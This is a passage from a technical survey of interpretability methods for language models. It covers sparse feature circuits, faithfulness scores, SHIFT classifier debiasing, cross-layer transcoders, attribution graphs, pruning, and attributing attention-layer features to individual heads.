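The averaging depends on the data. The agreement prompts come from templates, so the subject always occupies the same position, and Marks and colleagues treated the same feature at two positions as two nodes. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond from one passage to another, so they summed a feature's effects over all positions in each text before averaging over texts, and each feature appears only once. In both cases, a feature that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can have an average effect near zero and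 be left out of the circuit.

An edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ has its own score. It estimates how much $D$ would change if $d$ received the value it would have with $u$ patched, while all the nodes between them kept their original values:

$$\mathrm{IE}(u \to d) \approx \nabla_d D \cdot \nabla_u^{\text{direct}} d \cdot (u' - u).$$

The middle term is the gradient of $d$ with respect to $u$, with the nodes in between held constant. If the upstream feature rises by 4, each unit of it adds 0.5 to the downstream feature, and each unit of the downstream feature adds 0.3 to $D$, the edge scores $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Edges also need a threshold, which Marks and colleagues set at about a tenth of the node threshold for the agreement circuits.

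Averaging over prompts can merge several mechanisms into one circuit. Marks and colleagues grouped text by the model's internal state to find thousands of narrow behaviours in Pythia-70M, without choosing them in advance, and computed a circuit for each. One group consisted of passages where the next word was "to" before a verb. These prompts looked like a single behaviour, but the features in the circuit revealed two separate routes. One handled words that "to" can follow immediately, as in "They were excited to", and the other handled objects that come before "to", as in "They asked us to".

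### Faithfulness and completeness

Individual scores do not establish that the selected nodes are enough to produce the behaviour together. To test this, Marks and colleagues *mean-ablated* everything outside the circuit $C$, which means that they set each of those nodes to its average value over the dataset. Write $m(C)$ for the average metric in this condition, $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every node ablated. Then

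$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's average preference for the right verb, and 0 means it does no better than the averages. *Completeness* is the same fraction for the rest of the model, $M \setminus C$, with the circuit ablated. Its ideal value is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit should be able to do the task.

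Suppose the metric is 3.0 for the intact model and 0.2 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone reaches 2.3, its faithfulness is 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75. If the model without the circuit reaches 0.48, the circuit's completeness score is 0.28 / 2.8 = 0.10.

Marks and colleagues measured both on prompts they had not used to find the circuit. Features in early layers tend to respond to specific words, and the new prompts contained different words, so the researchers evaluated only the last two thirds of each circuit. The evaluation therefore does not test the account of how the model first recognises a plural noun.

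### Agreement circuits made of features and of neurons

The agreement prompts had four structures. In the simplest, the subject comes just before the verb ("The parents"). In the other three, the verb belongs inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars").

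On average across the four, about 100 feature nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. When Marks and colleagues ran the same search on neurons, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. In the completeness test, ablating only a few feature nodes removed the models' ability to do the task, while the same result required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

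Counting nodes this way favours the feature circuits, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did moderate harm, but removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be.

Circuit size also depends on which activations count as neurons. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, including the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, where nothing makes individual coordinates meaningful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B using the neurons inside the MLP layers. Circuits of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates,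 but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better scoring method, RelP. It computes gradients as if the non-linear parts of the model were linear on the given prompt, holding attention weights and scaling factors fixed. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete when measured on the original model. These circuits need no error nodes because neurons are part of the model rather than an approximation of it.

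Circuit size is therefore no longer a good argument for features over neurons, at least for this task, but interpretability may still be one. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable Pythia's units were on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 33, randomly chosen features 53, and the features with the largest effects on agreement 62. However, the neurons in this comparison again included output coordinates, so the ratings are weak evidence about the neurons that Arora and colleagues used. Features of the attention output can also represent the information that attention heads carry, whereas a circuit of MLP neurons has no nodes for it.

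### The circuits that people have read

The circuits that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand are smaller than those with high faithfulness. For agreement after a relative clause, they tuned the threshold to keep the labelling manageable and faithfulness above 0.2. The resulting circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, both with a faithfulness of 0.21.

In a prompt like "The girls that the assistants hate", the labelled features suggest two routes to the plural verb. In the first, features at "girls" detect a plural noun, and some of them then promote plural verbs in general. In the second, features at "that" detect the start of the relative clause, and attention moves the subject's number to the end of the clause, where other features promote a plural verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase and track its number. The circuits for agreement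 after a prepositional phrase share more than 85% of their features with the relative-clause circuits, so both models seem to process the two structures in much the same way.

This is a plausible account of agreement, but a faithfulness of 0.21 means that the nodes behind it reproduce only about a fifth of the behaviour on their own. Some of those nodes have no identified meaning. The diagram of the Pythia circuit that Marks and colleagues presented at a conference in April 2025 includes 17 error nodes. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude, from the damage caused by removing residual-stream errors, that the circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder whose function cannot be determined from the SAE's reconstruction accuracy.

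This objection can be partly answered, because the low score follows from a decision about how many features to label, and larger circuits found by the same method do explain most of the performance. The figure of 100 nodes for Pythia is an average over four structures, and some of the 86 nodes that reach only 0.21 lie in the early layers that the evaluation skips. These facts help explain why the two results seem hard to reconcile, though Marks and colleagues do not say whether they account for the whole difference. A low faithfulness score also does not make the labelled features irrelevant, since each one has a large estimated effect on the output, and the completeness results show that the model can lose the behaviour when only a few such nodes are missing.

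But there is no evidence that the unlabelled nodes fit the same explanation. Many of the labelled features at the subject respond to particular words, such as "mothers", "athletes" or "doctors". The unlabelled nodes could be more detectors of this kind, which would fit the explanation, or they could belong to a third route that nobody has described. Labelling a random sample of nodes in the larger circuits would help to show which is true.

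### SHIFT: editing a classifier by removing features

Labels can also be useful if they let someone predict the effect of an edit. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes those irrelevant to its task.

They used Bias in Bios, a set of short professional biographies, and trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. They then tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The procedure had four steps:

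1. Compute a circuit for the classifier's accuracy on the training data, setting features to zero because there are no prompt pairs.
2. Read the passages that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data, using the edited model's activations.

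Researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. For example, they removed a feature that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", but kept one that was active on words such as "RN" and "nurse".

The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

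| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
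| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, though it used no labels from balanced data to train or to choose features. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the result depends on which features the person picks.

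Marks and colleagues also tried selecting features automatically. They used the balanced labels to find the features most responsible for detecting gender, then removed as many as a person had chosen by judgement. This did no better than human judgement in Pythia and slightly better in Gemma. The same method worked poorly with neurons, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped to identify the profession. The researchers had planned to have a person choose neurons too, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

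The concept bottleneck, the strongest competitor to SHIFT, gives the classifier only the similarity between a biography and 20 keywords such as "hospital", "surgery" and "tenure". In Gemma, it clearly beat the version of SHIFT without retraining, because removing 43 features had damaged the model's activations. The concept bottleneck requires someone to list the relevant concepts in advance, whereas SHIFT requires them to recognise irrelevant ones.

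The test is limited to one dataset and one spurious cue, gender, which is easy to recognise in a feature's activating passages. The researchers also knew what the cue was, although the method does not require this. For Gemma, they used the balanced set to choose the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement.

A benchmark score called spurious correlation removal tests a similar edit but uses a trained classifier to choose the features. Shi and colleagues report that a 2026 audit advised against using the score, partly because it ranked a dictionary of correct features below 11 of 35 trained ones. That result does not undermine the accuracies in the table, because a person chose those features, but it is a reason not to assume that an automated version of SHIFT measures the same thing.

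### Which head delivered the feature

In the agreement circuit for Pythia, one of the important nodes at "hate" is an attention feature that is active at the end of plural noun phrases and promotes plural verbs. The node's label shows its token position and that it belongs to an attention layer, but doesn't name a head. The SAE's input is the summed output of the layer's heads, so the feature could come from one head or from several together.

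For Gemma, the attention SAEs read the heads' outputs before the output matrix $W_O$ combines them. Each feature's direction therefore has a separate block of numbers for every head. The circuit still treats the feature as a single node and does not record how much each head contributed.

The edges do not show which head was responsible either. An edge from "plural noun" at "girls" to the attention feature at "hate" comes from a gradient that passes through every head in the layer, and through both the OV and QK paths. A high edge score could therefore mean that a head copied the plural information from "girls", or that the information changed where a head attended. Attribution graphs remove the ambiguity between the OV and QK paths by holding the attention weights fixed, but a researcher still has to divide each edge among the heads it passes through to identify the head.

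## Tracing features through MLP layers

Marks and colleagues compute the edges in their circuits from gradients. If only the residual stream and attention heads with fixed attention weights lie between two features, the gradient holds for changes of any size. If there is an MLP layer between them, the gradient can vary greatly from one prompt to the next.

One feature's effect on another through an MLP layer can change with the text even though the model's weights stay the same, so a single number may not describe the connection. Suppose a "surname" feature adds equally to the inputs of two neurons. The first neuron's output raises a later "citation" feature, and the second neuron's output lowers it by the same amount. If the rest of the text leaves only the first neuron above zero, a stronger "surname" feature makes "citation" stronger. If only the second neuron is above zero, it makes "citation"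 weaker, and if both are, the effects cancel.

A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues trace circuits by adding these neurons to the graph as nodes, but an analyst then has to interpret them. Most other work replaces the layer with something easier to interpret.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) and Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, did this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same formulas as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP layer's output $y$ from the layer's input $x$:

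$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f, \qquad L = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| .$$

This network also contains a ReLU and has the same structure as an MLP layer, only wider. But the sparsity penalty keeps nearly all of its features at zero on any one token, and people can often label the few that are active. The features can therefore be nodes of the graph, so an edge ends at one ReLU instead of passing through thousands.

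Let $d_i$ be the direction that an upstream feature $i$ writes, and $e_j$ the row of $W_e$ that belongs to a downstream feature $j$. At the same token position, feature $i$ adds

$$f_i \,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

to the sum that $j$'s ReLU receives. The dot product depends only on weights, so it is the same on every prompt. If an upstream feature was the main cause of a downstream one on one prompt, the researcher can expect it to have the same effect on another, unless other features there push the opposite way.

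Ge and colleagues used such sums to study a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. They gave the model a string with one pair of brackets nested inside another. An opening-bracket feature in the first MLP layer's transcoder supplied 104% of the studied feature's activation just after the first bracket and 314% after the inner pair had closed. Shares can exceed 100% because other features, here mainly one for closing brackets, contribute negatively.

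However, these sums describe the transcoder, not the layer it replaces. Training only pushes the transcoder to match the layer's outputs, so it may compute them differently.

### Cross-layer transcoders

When each layer has its own transcoder, graphs often contain long chains of nearly identical features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". One likely reason is that the norm of the residual stream grows with depth in many models, so layers have to write old information again at a larger magnitude to keep its relative size from shrinking.

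Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, therefore used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of the MLP there,

$$a^\ell = \operatorname{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k .$$

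JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for every layer it writes to, so a feature that reads at layer 3 of an 18-layer model has 16 directions. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

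where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ joins all the directions of feature $i$ into one long vector. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, a higher activation costs almost nothing more. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features. It also includes the length of the directions, so they don't need a fixed length as they do in an SAE with the simpler penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

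The CLT reduced the seven Copenhagen steps to features in layer 1. In graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But shortening the path can remove steps that the model really takes. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model also works this way, the CLT's shorter path misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

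The extra directions also make CLTs compute-intensive to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, trained on three times as much text, would take about 3,800 hours. They still found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders given the same training compute. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations, compared CLTs and per-layer transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2. The CLTs were generally better, but not dramatically.

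### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". (The tokenizer marks capital letters with a separate token, so "DAG" counts as one token.) Before they can draw a graph, they have to turn the model into one whose parts add up:

1. They replace the output of every MLP layer with the CLT's reconstruction. This gives the *replacement model*.
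2. They run the original model on the prompt and record the error at each layer and token position, which is the real MLP output minus the reconstruction. They add these errors back as constants.
3. They fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream before each layer, at the values from the original run.

The result of all three steps is the *local replacement model*, which is valid for this prompt only.

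Step 1 alone changes the model substantially, because each layer's errors affect the inputs of the next. With the largest CLT, the replacement model and the original 18-layer model agreed on the most likely next token for about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

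After steps 2 and 3, the activations and logits exactly match those of the original model. The added errors guarantee this match however bad the CLT is, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve around one point, where the match is exact at the point and gets worse further away. Researchers have to test separately whether the two models respond alike when someone changes a feature.

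### Computing the edges

The only non-linear steps left in the local replacement model are the thresholds of the features. The *attribution graph* has a node for each active feature at each token position, each token of the prompt, each error vector and each likely next token. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a *virtual weight*:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J^{\,\ell}\, e_t .$$

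Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J^{\,\ell}$ represents all routes from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$ that use only the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. It excludes routes through MLP layers because those pass through other features and have their own edges. For an error node or a token, a single vector replaces the activation and the directions.

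Suppose a "Digital" feature has activation 5, and a head at the last token puts 0.4 of its attention on the word "Digital". The head's OV matrix maps the feature's direction to a vector whose dot product with $e_t$ is 0.5. The virtual weight along this route is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the edge is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. If other features add 0.9 and error nodes add 0.3, the target receives 2.2 in total. Its activation is also 2.2 if its threshold is lower than that. The error nodes' share, about 14% of the total, is unexplained.

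The edges into a feature always add up to its input. One backward pass from that feature computes all of them, so the compute needed to build a graph grows with the number of active features rather than the number of pairs of features.

An edge that connects two features at the same position through the residual stream alone has the same virtual weight on every prompt. Edges through attention heads also depend on the attention weights, which are held fixed in the graph and not explained by it.

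### Replacement and completeness scores

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues compute the influence of each node on the output along all paths. They take the absolute values of the edges and divide them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ contains the influence along paths of two steps, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

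$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

They then average each node's influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by the probability of each token.

Two scores measure how much of this influence the features explain. Every path starts at a prompt token or an error node, since only these nodes have no inputs. The *replacement score* is the share of the total influence that starts at tokens. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

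In an invented graph, the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the feature by 0.9, which gives (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) / 1.9 = 0.71. Completeness is higher because it counts all of the feature's input to the output, even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained.

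The prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", gives these scores:

| Dictionary (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The path lengths may explain why the replacement scores differ so much more than the completeness scores. If 80% of every node's input were explained and a path had 2.3 steps, about 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 of the influence would trace back to the prompt. With 78% and 3.7 steps, the figure would be 0.40. Both results are close to the measured scores, but this is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt. If this explanation is right, the main benefit of the CLT is that its paths have fewer steps at which errors can enter.

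A replacement model that predicts the next token better doesn't always give better graphs. Lindsey and colleagues further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's next-token probabilities closer to the original model's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

In some graphs, the errors leave little to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspelled words, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

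### Pruning

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of the total. They then do the same for the remaining edges, with a limit of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The influence of a removed node counts as error, so pruning lowers both scores. The table shows the effect on a graph for another acronym, in which the model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG":

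| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand as a compromise. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but raises the unexplained share of the inputs from 13% to 30%.

Ge and colleagues prune during the backward pass instead of after it. When a node's score is below the threshold, they stop the gradient there, so that earlier nodes' scores don't include influence that passes through nodes left out of the final graph. On 20 indirect object identification prompts, this recovered more of the logit than pruning afterwards did for the same number of nodes.

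A researcher can also get a small graph by training a sparser transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining sparser training with pruning works best. They suggest training with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones.

Neither method can recover features that were never in the graph. Attribution graphs contain only active features, but a model's behaviour sometimes depends on a feature being kept inactive. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. To find this suppression, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

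### Supernodes and the acronym graph

Even after pruning, several nodes often have the same role. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it only matters that the word starts with "D", and all three features raise the activation of the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one *supernode*. To measure the connection between two supernodes, they average the share of input that each feature in the target supernode gets from the source supernode, giving more weight to target features that get most of their input from outside their own supernode.

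In the simplified graph, three paths lead to "DAG", starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes to features at the last token that promote the word's first letter in the correct position in the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues label these features "say D\_", "say \_A" and so on. The features connect to a "say DAG" supernode, some of them through a "say DA\_" supernode, and "say DAG" connects to the logit. The word features also have direct edges to the logit, which represent influence that attention heads carry without any further MLP step. Other features that detect an acronym beginning with "N" also raise the logit.

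The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, for example by marking which letter the prompt has already supplied. If so, the graph accounts well for how the letters reach the output but omits part of how the model keeps them in order.

Supernodes are needed partly because the dictionary's features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the CLT grew. A larger dictionary therefore explains more of the computation but leaves more features to group together.

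Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar directions or similar edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Automation is hard because the method would have to work out which property matters on each prompt. The "Digital" features belong together here because of their first letter, but a useful grouping might separate them on a prompt about the meaning of "digital". Grouping by hand is risky because a researcher who expects a certain mechanism can choose groups that make the graph appear to show it.

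### The greater-than circuit

One way to check these graphs is to apply the method to a behaviour that researchers have already explained another way. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced this behaviour to particular MLP neurons that together lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise the logits of years after it. The boundary moves when the starting year changes.

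*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests CLTs on this task. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small, and its replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely next tokens. They then ran about 100 prompts with different starting years and measured how much each feature directly raised or lowered the logit of every possible end year.

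| Feature | Starting years where it has an effect | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all | after 12, most strongly after 60 |
| 407684 | nearly all | after about 15 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | only 11 | around 11 |
| 402486 | before 27 | the same low years |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |
| 475549 | mostly years ending in 1 | years ending in 2 |

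Some of these features clearly help with the task. Feature 425104 had the strongest edge to "18". In ordinary text, it activates before later dates in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But its effect hardly depends on the starting year, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Feature 461858 depends on the starting year but works only within a narrow range. Feature 402486 promotes small numbers, which is wrong for most starting years, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features.

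The parity feature, 399423, has no obvious counterpart in the earlier circuit. It is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general. It would be surprising if the model used such a feature here, and the evidence for this interpretation is mostly the text on which the feature is active.

Goodfire used the CLT to find relevant features with little manual work, but these features do not reproduce the mechanism that Hanna, Liu and Variengien described. This may be partly because Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many. Features like 461858 could exist for every range of starting years, and together they might behave like the neurons. Goodfire also measured only each feature's direct effect on the logits, which leaves out its effects through later features.

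The remaining possibility is that the CLT divides the computation differently from the model. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition contain features for particular combinations of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

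Some features of this kind are unavoidable. The input to a feature is a sum, and if each of the two numbers contributes separately, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature with a threshold of zero that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 has a positive left side, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and intermediate features have to come first. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this limit applies to the model's own neurons as well as to the CLT. The limit explains why intermediate steps are needed, but not why they should be lookups for particular digits rather than parts of a helix.

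### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph traces one computation, such as 36 + 59, not addition in general. Some of the virtual weights in a transcoder are constant across prompts, but in practice researchers can't read the connections from the weights alone, because millions of features share the residual stream and many pairs have large weights by accident. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of 150 million tokens.

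They therefore rescale the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how active $i$ tends to be when $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}^{*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij} .$$

For a feature that promotes the names of games, rescaling the weights removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the rescaled weight is zero. The method also covers only connections at the same token position.

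Restricting the set of features worked better. Among features active on two-digit additions, most connections made sense without rescaling, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Few other behaviours have a complete list of prompts that would make this restriction possible.

### Open tools

Researchers outside the large companies can now build these graphs too. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes, prunes and displays an attribution graph for a single prompt. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters for which transcoders exist, including Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and several of the Qwen3 models. In one demonstration, Gemma 2 2B completed "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained Texas features as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues found the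 same step for a similar prompt, along with direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

The website Neuronpedia runs the library in a browser. It also offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, made with a method from the research group OpenMOSS, in which sparse units replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs.

The library needs transcoders that someone has already trained. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) published code for training CLTs and used it on Llama 3.2 1B. Their CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama. These are higher than the scores for the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts differ, so the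 comparison doesn't show that the CLTs are better.

CLT-Forge also uses a language model to label features. Users still group the features themselves, and can then draw edges between groups and change a whole group at once. Hanna and colleagues describe labelling and grouping in their library as highly manual, and say this makes it harder to combine graphs from many prompts into one account of a task.

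## Which heads carry a feature

To assign a feature to heads, researchers either train the SAE on the heads' outputs before the model sums them or calculate how much of the influence between two features passes through each head's OV path.

### SAEs that keep the heads apart

Each attention head computes a vector $z_h$, the attention-weighted sum of its value vectors, before the output matrix $W_O$ acts. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer with 64 numbers each, so concatenating one layer's vectors gives 768 numbers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on these concatenated vectors for every layer of GPT-2 small and for one layer each of two other models. It used one SAE per layer rather than one per head because several heads may write one feature together.

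The direction $d_i$ of each feature then has 12 blocks, one per head. Kissane and colleagues use the length of head $k$'s block, relative to the others, as a rough measure of how strongly that head writes the feature:

$$\text{share}_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert} .$$

The shares agree with earlier findings about some heads. Late-layer features that predict a name that appeared earlier in the text have their largest blocks at heads 9.6 and 9.9, two of the Name Movers in the IOI circuit. A layer 10 feature that lowers the logits of tokens already in the text has its largest block at 10.7, one of the Negative Name Movers. Other features are spread across several heads. For a layer 2 feature that is active just after the name "Dave", the three largest shares are 18%, 17% and 14%, while an even split would give each head about 8%.

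Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 random features in each layer of GPT-2 small and judged 80% of them interpretable on average, but only 60% in layer 8.

Researchers can also use weights to find the heads that read a feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplies the feature's direction by the query and key matrices of each head in the next layer.

### Direct feature attribution

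The shares of the weights are the same for every text. To find out which heads activated a feature on one particular token, Kissane and colleagues split the activation itself. The feature's encoder row $e_i$ also has one block per head, so the input to its ReLU is a sum over heads. With the attention weights fixed, each head's vector is in turn a sum over the tokens it attends to:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_h e_{i,h}^\top z_h + b_i = \sum_h \sum_s \alpha_h(t,s)\; e_{i,h}^\top W_V^{h}\, x_s + b_i .$$

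Here $\alpha_h(t,s)$ is the weight that head $h$ at token $t$ puts on token $s$, $x_s$ is the normalised residual stream at $s$, and $b_i$ is a constant. Each term of the double sum is the contribution of one head and one source token. Kissane and colleagues call this *direct feature attribution* (DFA).

An earlier post by the same group, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, applied the method to a two-layer model. One feature in that model promotes "board" by induction. If "blackboard" appears in the text and "black" then appears again, the feature is active on the second "black". Induction head 1.6 alone accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. Most of that head's contribution came from earlier "board" tokens, and nearly all of it did when the feature was strongly active.

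Another feature in the same model is active in questions that start with "Which", and several heads contribute to it. The three most important all copy mainly from the word "Which", but their attention patterns differ slightly. In a text where the word occurred twice, head 1.7 attended mostly to the later occurrence, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. The heads could be doing one job together or several similar jobs whose results add up, and the researchers didn't determine which.

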